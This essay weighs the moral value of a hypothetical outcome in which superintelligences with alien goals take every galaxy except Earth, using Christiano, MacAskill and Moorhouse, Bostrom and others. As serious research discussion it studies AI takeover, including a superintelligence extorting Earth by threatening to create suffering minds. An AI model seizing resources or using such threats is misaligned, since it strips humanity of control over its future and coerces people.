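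In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano considered whether an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, could still be a good successor to humanity. He set aside what would happen to people on Earth and asked whether they would be glad about what the AI did with the other stars. He guessed that unaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build aligned ones. He was very unsure and thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

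Christiano rejects the idea that people should be happy for AIs whatever the AIs choose to do. Some people think of AIs as humanity's children, but he finds it just as accurate to compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the universe and maximise some strange goal descended from profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

Christiano also separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an AI can suffer, so that people should treat it well. The second is whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants, and this question matters much more for the long-run future. Someone can believe that an AI deserves kindness without wanting it to own a galaxy. Christiano also worries that people may sympathize with the wrong AIs, because companies will be able to build ones that seem sympathetic.

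Yet Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather put them in charge than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulated Earth. Its members would owe humans nothing, but they would have arisen in much the same way, and he finds it hard to see why their happiness should matter less.

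Christiano then imagines that many civilisations face the same risky choice. They could test whether simulated civilisations would hand over control in their position, and release only those that would. Considerate civilisations would then trade places and avoid the risk of extinction. He admits that the plan is impractical and even "completely insane", and uses it only to show that good successors are possible.

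One commenter objected that such a civilisation would be good only because its values happened to resemble human ones, so it would be aligned in the sense that matters. This is relevant because alien goals, in the Earth-only outcome, are by definition ones that humans would not endorse on reflection. Christiano's good successors probably would not have alien goals in this sense. Neither would an AI that considers the interests of all sentient beings, which a commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, an essay about Christiano's post, proposes as a less human-centred goal. Christiano's 25% is an average that includes AIs like these, so the figure for AIs with alien goals should be much lower.

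An AI with alien goals could still produce something valuable by accident. If its favourite objects happened to be conscious and happy, people might be glad they existed. Christiano doubts this would add much value, because nobody would be trying to make their experiences good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Losing the Future*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a feature of minds to appear in the far future mainly if something wants it there. The chess computer Deep Blue played very well without pleasure or pain, and adding them would not have made it more efficient. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could do without consciousness too. An AI that wasn't conscious would have no reason to become conscious, and one that was might remove its consciousness to save resources.

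Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the chance a superintelligence will care about consciousness is significantly less than 50%, and that the chance it will care about happy experiences is lower still. Even an AI that cared about happiness could fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as possible forever. They would consider this a tragedy compared with a universe of varied lives. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, might consider the same universe nearly perfect. On that view, it could be worth more than anything humans would have built, even though most people would reject the AI's goal.

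*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* rejects the idea that only humans matter, and welcomes a universe of strange civilisations, including some that humans would struggle to understand. But most possible minds don't share that wish, and one that takes every resource leaves no room for anybody else. In a parable illustrating this, an AI builds galaxies full of puppets that put on endlessly varied and complicated shows, but the shows have no audience because neither the puppets nor the AI can feel anything.

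In that parable, the AI also burns the planets of young alien civilisations, because the ban protects only Earth. If any such civilisations exist within reach, the Earth-only outcome could destroy existing lives as well as prevent possible ones, and even a strict person-affecting view would have to count the destroyed lives as a loss.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a forum post, argues that people who expect almost no value from unaligned AIs often picture a paperclip maximiser and assume that an AI's preferences would be more or less random. AIs that learn from human writing may have less peculiar preferences. A defender of the post's position could add that consciousness may come with advanced intelligence, that AIs might have richer experiences than people do, and that most humans don't try to maximise happiness either. These are fair objections to treating q as zero for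 unaligned AIs in general, but they are weaker for the Earth-only outcome, which assumes that the AIs' goals are alien.

If consciousness does come with intelligence, it could also make things worse. An AI that is indifferent to experience has no reason to prefer pleasant experiences, and it might build workers that feel pain if pain is an efficient way to direct them. MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should weigh four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. Suppose that 5% of the galaxies' resources supported happy minds and 1% supported equally intense suffering. The result would be slightly good with a weight of four (5 − 4 = 1), but with a weight of ten it would be worse than if the AIs had made only paperclips (5 − 10 = −5).

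### What humans would have done with the galaxies

The Earth-only outcome looks worst when compared with a future in which humans use every galaxy as well as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that humans would probably not use the galaxies that well even if they survived, kept control and became enormously rich. They call a future mostly great if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They conclude that most futures would have far less than half that value.

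"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it. Everybody is happy, free and safe, wars have ended, and nature has recovered. The Earth-only outcome at its best could look much like this. But the society might still be tiny compared with what was possible. It might treat conscious software as property, or give it votes and lose everything distinctively human once software became the majority. It might fill its worlds with blissful minds that have no friends or knowledge, even though friendship and knowledge matter, or discourage such minds even though only bliss matters. In every case the inhabitants could be perfectly content, so nobody would notice the mistake.

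MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of a future as the product of separate factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity. If five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. That is only about 6% of the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48. More than half of all futures in the model are worth less than 0.01. The model is only an illustration, since real factors may be correlated and people may deliberately improve the weakest one. But it illustrates how a future could do fairly well on average across the factors and still lose most of its value through serious failures in one or two of them.

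On linear views, some uses of resources probably produce far more value than others, just as the best health programmes save many more lives per dollar than typical ones. A civilisation could therefore fill every galaxy with free and happy people and still miss most of the available value, because its use of resources was good but far from the best.

The Earth-only outcome looks little better when compared with a realistic future instead of an ideal one. MacAskill thinks that the average future in which humanity survives is worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. If it is worth 10%, then on the linear view Earth alone keeps 10⁻²⁹ of the value of a realistic human future, compared with 10⁻³⁰ of an ideal one. On the logarithmic view, the share stays close to 1%. But by MacAskill's estimate, the superintelligences would be taking away at most a tenth of the best feasible future, because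 humans would have wasted the rest anyway.

A future could achieve a low percentage of the possible value without anyone having a bad life. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one as barren or neutral. Even the present world, with all its harm and pain removed, might be worth less than that.

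The difficulty of using galaxies well applies to superintelligences too. If the best uses are rare, an AI pursuing an unrelated goal would be very unlikely to hit on one. Humans are more likely to, because some of them would be trying. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the people who care about the best uses might get most of what they want by trading with everybody else. If only one person in a hundred used their galaxies in the best possible way, that would be 40 million galaxies out of four billion. On the linear view, this would achieve 1% of all possible value, or 10²⁸ times what Earth could provide if it were all humans had.

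The strongest reason to doubt that humans would do better than superintelligences is that humans might do great harm. Humans now keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries. If people took such farms to other galaxies, or treated conscious software as badly, the human future could have negative value. On a linear view, a universe of paperclips would then be better, and the superintelligences would have prevented a loss by taking the galaxies.

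Whether this is likely depends on how far people would change in the time it would take to settle the galaxies. Slavery was legal in most societies for thousands of years and is now illegal almost everywhere. People may also be able to produce meat without animals long before they reach another galaxy. But technology can create new victims, and conscious software would be cheaper to exploit than animals. Superintelligences' values have less room to improve, because they would protect their final goals from change, and a galaxy they had already turned into paperclips would be hard to convert to another use.

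## Whether the outcome should count as a success

People who call the Earth-only outcome a success and people who call it a disaster are often comparing it with different things. Compared with extinction, it saves more than eight billion lives. Compared with today, it lets people keep what they own, though some would lose their wages. Compared with a future in which humans control the galaxies, it gives up all but about one part in 10³⁰ of the starlight. People now alive stand to gain the most and, on most measures, lose the least.

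### Twenty megawatts each

Earth receives about 20 megawatts of sunlight for each of the 8.3 billion people alive today, while the average person uses about 2 kilowatts. Nobody could collect all of it, because forests, crops and the weather depend on the same light. But 1% of it would give each person 200 kilowatts, a hundred times today's average. Air and clouds stop about half the light before it reaches the surface, so panels that turned a fifth of the rest into electricity would have to cover a tenth of the planet to supply that much. Covering a thousandth of the planet would be enough to double today's use.

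Most of what people want takes far less energy than this. Someone who wants a warm house, good food, children, travel, and time to paint or study mathematics would have enough for all of it.

Rank is different, because it depends on what others have. Someone who wants humans to be the most capable beings cannot have that alongside superintelligences running on whole stars, however many megawatts she gets. But most people compare themselves with colleagues and neighbours, and on Earth those would still be human.

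Indefinite growth is also impossible, but it is impossible under every outcome. In *The future of growth*, Vinding cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year. In about 400 years, people would be using all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Collecting the Sun's whole output would let growth continue until about 1,350 years from now, and using all the stars in the Milky Way would extend it to 2,500 years, if people could cross the galaxy that fast. People confined to Earth would therefore face a much lower limit on growth, but access to other galaxies would not remove the limit.

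People confined to Earth also couldn't outlive the Sun, though it is doubtful that anybody now alive could have lived that long anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. The average person would then live another 1,400 years, compared with about 40 now. But fewer than one person in a thousand would still be alive after 10,000 years, and only about one of the 8.3 billion people alive today would be left after 33,000. The death of the Sun would matter only to people who could also survive accidents, for example by keeping backup copies of their minds, which Bostrom leaves out of the estimate.

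### What help from the AIs would add

The 1,400 years depend on medicine that the ban does not require anyone to provide. About 170,000 people die every day, and if the superintelligences left for the stars without sharing any cures, people would go on dying at that rate until human scientists developed better medicine. For most people, life in the Earth-only outcome would then be a lot like life today.

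Bostrom uses these figures to ask how large a risk of killing everybody would be worth taking to get superintelligence. Launching it with a risk x raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97%. The same arithmetic applies to the Earth-only outcome for a person who just wants to live as long as possible. Suppose she can either have that outcome for certain or take a gamble, in which humans control superintelligence and cure ageing with probability p and otherwise go extinct. If the AIs in the Earth-only outcome offer no medicine, she has 40 years there, and the gamble is better once p is above 40/1,400, or about 3%. If they cure ageing, she already has the 1,400 years, and no gamble is worth taking.

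Few people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, a person would need a 17% chance of winning before she gambled away a future in which the AIs shared no medicine. If the AIs cured ageing, she would still have no reason to gamble. Whether living people should call the outcome a success therefore depends more on whether the AIs are willing to share medicine than on how much of the universe humans keep.

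Helping would use very little of the AIs' resources, so people might be able to buy their help, or to run their own research systems on Earth's energy. But a cure that arrived a century late would not help anyone over forty who had not already gained extra decades some other way.

### Is that enough?

Someone who thinks this outcome is enough can argue that it meets a standard people already apply elsewhere. People don't call a cancer treatment a failure if it cures the patient but doesn't make her richer. If the AIs share their medicine, every living person could have a longer and more comfortable life than any king has had, and the only people who miss out are people who never exist. Humanity's future on Earth could also be long. If ten billion people at a time lived for a century each until Earth became too hot, in about a billion years, the total would be 10¹⁷ lives, roughly a million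 times as many as there have been so far.

That total depends on extending the ban to people not yet born, and on their wanting children. It also does not satisfy someone who thinks that each additional good life matters, because the reachable stars could have held 4 × 10³⁰ people at any one time. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans*, a post that proposes reserving Earth or the solar system for people, ranks humanity's survival as a lower level of success than survival with control of the future. The commenter thinks losing control is much more likely than everybody dying.

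Living people can also care about the long future. They write wills and plant trees that will take a century to mature, so a verdict based only on how long and how comfortably they live leaves out part of what they want. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone defending the paper's approach treats its focus on existing people as at most one caucus in a "moral parliament", without claiming it is the correct stance. But most people's concerns about the long future are for children, countries and traditions, which could survive on Earth. Only someone who cares about settling the stars in particular, or about how many people there will ever be, would count the outcome as a great loss.

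*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* doubts that people who say they would accept a tiny share of the universe in return for a longer life really mean it. It argues that anyone who cared that much about surviving could pay for cryonics, which freezes the body after death in the hope that later technology can revive it, and humanity could then take its time. But hardly anyone pays for cryonics. A commenter replies that a restored brain might belong to somebody else with the same memories, and doubts that the storage would survive a period of upheaval. The post is right that cryonics would reduce what people lose by waiting if it worked. But someone can reasonably doubt that it works and still expect superintelligent medicine to help people who are still alive.

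### One planet for certain, or a chance of everything

For humanity as a whole, the choice is between the Earth-only outcome for certain and a gamble in which humans control the galaxies and use them well with probability p, and go extinct otherwise. By the test that MacAskill and Moorhouse apply to futures, the two options are equally good when p equals e, the share of value that Earth alone keeps.

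Each of the three curves for the value of resources therefore gives a break-even chance:

- On the linear curve it is about 10⁻³⁰, which is the chance of winning a one-in-a-million lottery five times in a row.
- On the logarithmic curve it is about 1%.
- On the curve that levels off below the scale of a planet it is about 99%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar case to show how strange the linear result is. They compare a guaranteed utopia limited to our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On linear views the gamble is far better than the utopia, and it would be about 10²⁵ times better than the Earth-only outcome. They think something is wrong with valuing the gamble so highly, even for somebody who would refuse to impose it on others. By refusing, that person would treat eight billion people much as the superintelligences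 in the Earth-only outcome do.

These figures assume that alien goals are worth nothing. If the AIs instead got a fraction q of the best possible value out of the galaxies, the Earth-only outcome would be worth e + q on the linear view. If the gamble fails because of a pandemic, and the galaxies stay empty, failure is worth nothing and the break-even chance is e + q. With q at 1%, the break-even chance rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 1%. But if the gamble fails because the same kind of AIs kill everybody, the galaxies go to alien goals anyway. The gamble is then worth p + (1 − p)q, and the break-even chance is e/(1 − q), which is still about 10⁻³⁰. If alien goals produced enough suffering to make q negative, extinction by pandemic would be better than the Earth-only outcome, and somebody with the linear view would choose the gamble even with no chance of winning.

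### Averaging over moral views

Few people are certain which curve is right, so a natural response is to weight each one by how likely it seems and take the average. If all three seem equally likely, the Earth-only outcome is worth (10⁻³⁰ + 0.01 + 0.99)/3, or about one third, so a gamble would need at least a one-in-three chance of human control to be worth taking.

That average implicitly assumes that all three curves agree on how much better human control is than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against scaling moral views in this way. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who had scaled her moral views to agree on the value of the best feasible future would then have had to cut the linear view's weight in ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be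 absurd to all but abandon a moral view because the universe turned out to be larger than expected.

The curves could instead be set to agree on the value of something familiar, such as a flourishing Earth. If that is worth 1 on every curve, all the galaxies together are worth about 1.01 on the curve that levels off, 100 on the logarithmic curve and 9 × 10²⁹ on the linear one. The average is 3 × 10²⁹, almost all of it from the linear curve, so the break-even chance falls to 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if the linear view had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the break-even chance would be about 10⁻²⁴. Greaves and Ord show more generally, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value favours whatever the total and critical-level views prefer, even for somebody who gives those views little credence.

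Views that look very different from the linear one can still give similar advice. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, if our choices leave a large enough population unaffected, average utilitarianism gives the same advice as a critical-level view. For example, suppose the universe already contains a vast number of animals and aliens with an average well-being of 10. Filling the galaxies with people at 40 would then raise the average more than having people only on Earth at 80. The average view preferred the Earth-only outcome only because the comparison left out the animals and aliens.

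MacAskill and Moorhouse also test the choice of scale on two policies:

| Policy | Best feasible future | Good life in one solar system | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They combine one unbounded view with two bounded ones, and the result depends on how they put the views on a common scale. If all three views assign the same value to the gap between extinction and the best future, the safety-focused policy wins easily and the upside-focused one is far worse than extinction. If each view's stakes are equal on average across possible outcomes, the safety-focused policy wins narrowly. If they match the views in pairs, using the judgements each pair shares, the upside-focused policy is far better. They draw no strong conclusions, but they think the two more plausible methods both give the unbounded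 view more influence over choices between good futures.

This should make people suspicious of averaging, because the view that assigns the highest stakes determines the result. A view on which each additional galaxy is worth more than the last would outweigh the linear view in turn. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views "ultra-fanatical", since they imply that settling space slightly sooner is worth a high risk of extinction.

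### Letting the views bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model a person's uncertainty about morality as bargaining among moral theories. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each theory has an agent, who receives a share of the person's resources that matches her confidence in the theory and can trade with the other agents. An agent's share doesn't increase if its theory implies higher stakes.

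Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the deal that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with no deal. To apply this to the galaxies, suppose two agents have equal weight and neither gets anything without a deal. One holds the linear view, counts only pleasure, and considers human lives a very poor use of energy. The other cares only about what people have. Let T be the whole endowment, about 9 × 10²⁹ times Earth's sunlight, and let x be the human share in the same units. The Nash solution maximises (1 − x/T) × v(x), where v is the second agent's value curve.

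| Second agent's curve | Human share if values are averaged, with Earth worth 1 on both curves | Human share if the agents bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off, v = x/(x + 0.01) | About 9% of Earth's sunlight | About 43,000 stars |
| Logarithmic, v = ln(1 + x) | About 44% of Earth's sunlight | 1.5% of everything, or 60 million galaxies |

Averaging would take away most of Earth's sunlight, because beyond the shares in the middle column, another watt adds more value as pleasure than as human comfort. Bargaining gives people thousands of stars in the first row and millions of galaxies in the second. Each agent falls short of its ideal by only about one part in 10¹⁶ in the first row, while in the second the linear agent gets 98.5% of its ideal and the other agent gets 94%. The first row is also robust to changes in confidence, since people would still get about 4,000 stars if the linear agent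 had 99% of the weight.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining does much of what its supporters hope for, but so does a version of averaging with a more carefully chosen scale, and they leave open which is better. Bargaining also has its own arbitrary element, since the result depends on what each agent would get without a deal.

### A galaxy for humans

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed dividing the universe in roughly this way. He imagined an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right, and supposed that hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters, was true. The AI would convert everything into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everybody would die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom preferred to set aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way" for humans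 and animals, and convert the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium. He thought a person could choose this and still place great weight on morality.

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, denies that. He thinks the pleasure in other galaxies is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way. Choosing the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which by utilitarian standards would be far worse than every wrong ever done on Earth. He compares dismissing the loss as a tiny fraction of the total to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do himself.

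His objection succeeds against anyone who is sure of hedonistic utilitarianism, because on a linear view a loss doesn't shrink when there is more pleasure elsewhere. A side constraint against killing would protect the people on Earth, but not the preserve's other hundred billion stars. The proposal makes more sense as a bargain between theories, in which fractions matter because they measure how much each theory gives up.

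If intelligence led to moral action by itself, there would be nothing to bargain over. Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, and every sufficiently intelligent system discovered this and acted on it, building a superintelligence would doom humanity. People would face the choice Bostrom describes only if they could decide what values to give the AI.

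Others have suggested similar divisions. A post on HedWeb imagines keeping roughly our Local Supercluster for sentient agents and surrounding it with hedonium. Classical utilitarians would demand the hedonium, and the author expects that most people who care about satisfying preferences, or only about preventing suffering, wouldn't mind it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people hold common-sense values and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a pleasant utopia while the minority took every other galaxy, and each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that are very efficient at being happy, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans the rest. They estimate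 that the last option is about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian and perhaps 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective.

All of these start from the galaxies and ask what humans might keep. Turning the question round, one can ask how large the human share must be before most views are nearly satisfied:

| What humans keep | Cost to someone who wants everything for pleasure | Value on the logarithmic curve | Value on the curve that levels off |
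|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁻³⁰ | 1% | 99% |
| The solar system | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| The Milky Way | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% of everything | 10⁻⁴ | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% of everything | 10⁻² | 93% | Over 99.9% |

A share of 0.01% would be 400,000 galaxies, or about five million stars for every living person. The loss becomes small in all three columns once the human share reaches some point between the Milky Way and 1% of the galaxies. By that standard, humans get much too little in the Earth-only outcome, although the AIs would give up almost nothing by making up the difference.

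Someone who thinks only human lives matter, and that each one counts equally, would get only 1% of what she wants from 1% of the galaxies, so no small share would satisfy her. Forethought warns that people with two different linear views generally have little to offer each other, and gives the example of two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. An environmentalist could strike a much better bargain with either believer. A paperclip maximiser that values every galaxy equally is in the same position as the believers. It could satisfy people who want one galaxy without giving up much, but not people who want them all.

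The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a similar split between people who want a recognisably human future and people who hope for a "worthy successor" that is radically different from humanity. It suggests that the two camps might trade. The Earth-only outcome gives the first camp one planet and gives the second camp nothing unless the AIs' goals make them worthy successors.

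Threats could also undermine any division of resources. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many animals. The ban in the Earth-only outcome protects only existing persons, so a superintelligence could similarly threaten to fill a galaxy with suffering minds unless people handed over Earth. Everybody who refused would keep their land, but compassionate people might give in. Forethought notes that, on many views, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out such threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

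### Rights as a fallback

Developers might aim for superintelligences that share human goals and also train them never to violate human rights, so that people survive if the first aim fails. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) gives a general reason for wanting such insurance, which is that rivals who might each win everything often do better by compromising than by fighting. On the logarithmic curve, for instance, getting the Milky Way for certain is worth 68% as much as getting every galaxy, so it is better than an even chance of getting them all.

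A rule is also safer than goodwill because the protection would have to last. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if wars and expropriations keep happening at their historical rate, but on the timescale of digital minds that run much faster than people, a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifetime. If those minds ran a thousand times faster and had one upheaval per century of their own time, a person would live through one every five weeks, or about 800 in 80 years. If each had only a 1% chance of ending the protection of humans, the chance of its lasting that long would be about 0.03%. Protection therefore has to be almost unbreakable. The ban is assumed to be that strong, but developers would find this very hard to achieve.

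The value of the fallback depends on how much pursuing it lowers the chance of keeping humans in control. Suppose that developers have a 50% chance of keeping control and that failure means extinction. Suppose also that training for the ban turns half of the failures into Earth-only outcomes but lowers the chance of human control. On the logarithmic curve, the training is worthwhile only if that chance stays above 49.75%. On the curve that levels off, the chance could fall to 1%. On the linear curve, a fall of more than about one part in 10³⁰ would be too much. Someone who wanted only to live as long as possible would accept a fall to about 49.3% if the AIs offered no medicine, and to zero if they cured ageing.

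The aims of giving an AI good goals and making it respect human rights may not compete much. The same system can have both, and training it to respect people's rights could also make it safer if its goals are only nearly right. It would be more dangerous to treat the fallback as good enough than to work on it. In Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence, which count only the interests of existing people, a lower risk of extinction usually favours launching sooner. A reliable ban on violating human rights would lower that risk without lowering the risk of losing the galaxies. People who care about themselves and those they know would then have less reason to wait, just when those who care about the long future most needed them to. A ban wrongly believed to be reliable would be worse still, because people would launch too early and die as a result.

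Settling for this fallback would also make it easy to forget how much small concessions from the AIs could improve it. A duty to share medicine would raise a living person's expected lifespan from about 40 years to 1,400. A rule against creating suffering minds would keep the outcome from becoming worse than extinction, and would remove a threat that could be used to extort Earth. If the Milky Way were reserved for humans, the value of the outcome would rise from 1% to 68% on the logarithmic curve, and the AIs would give up one galaxy in four billion. On the linear view, the extra galaxy would add almost nothing, and it would be far better if the AIs agreed to use 1% of the galaxies for good lives.
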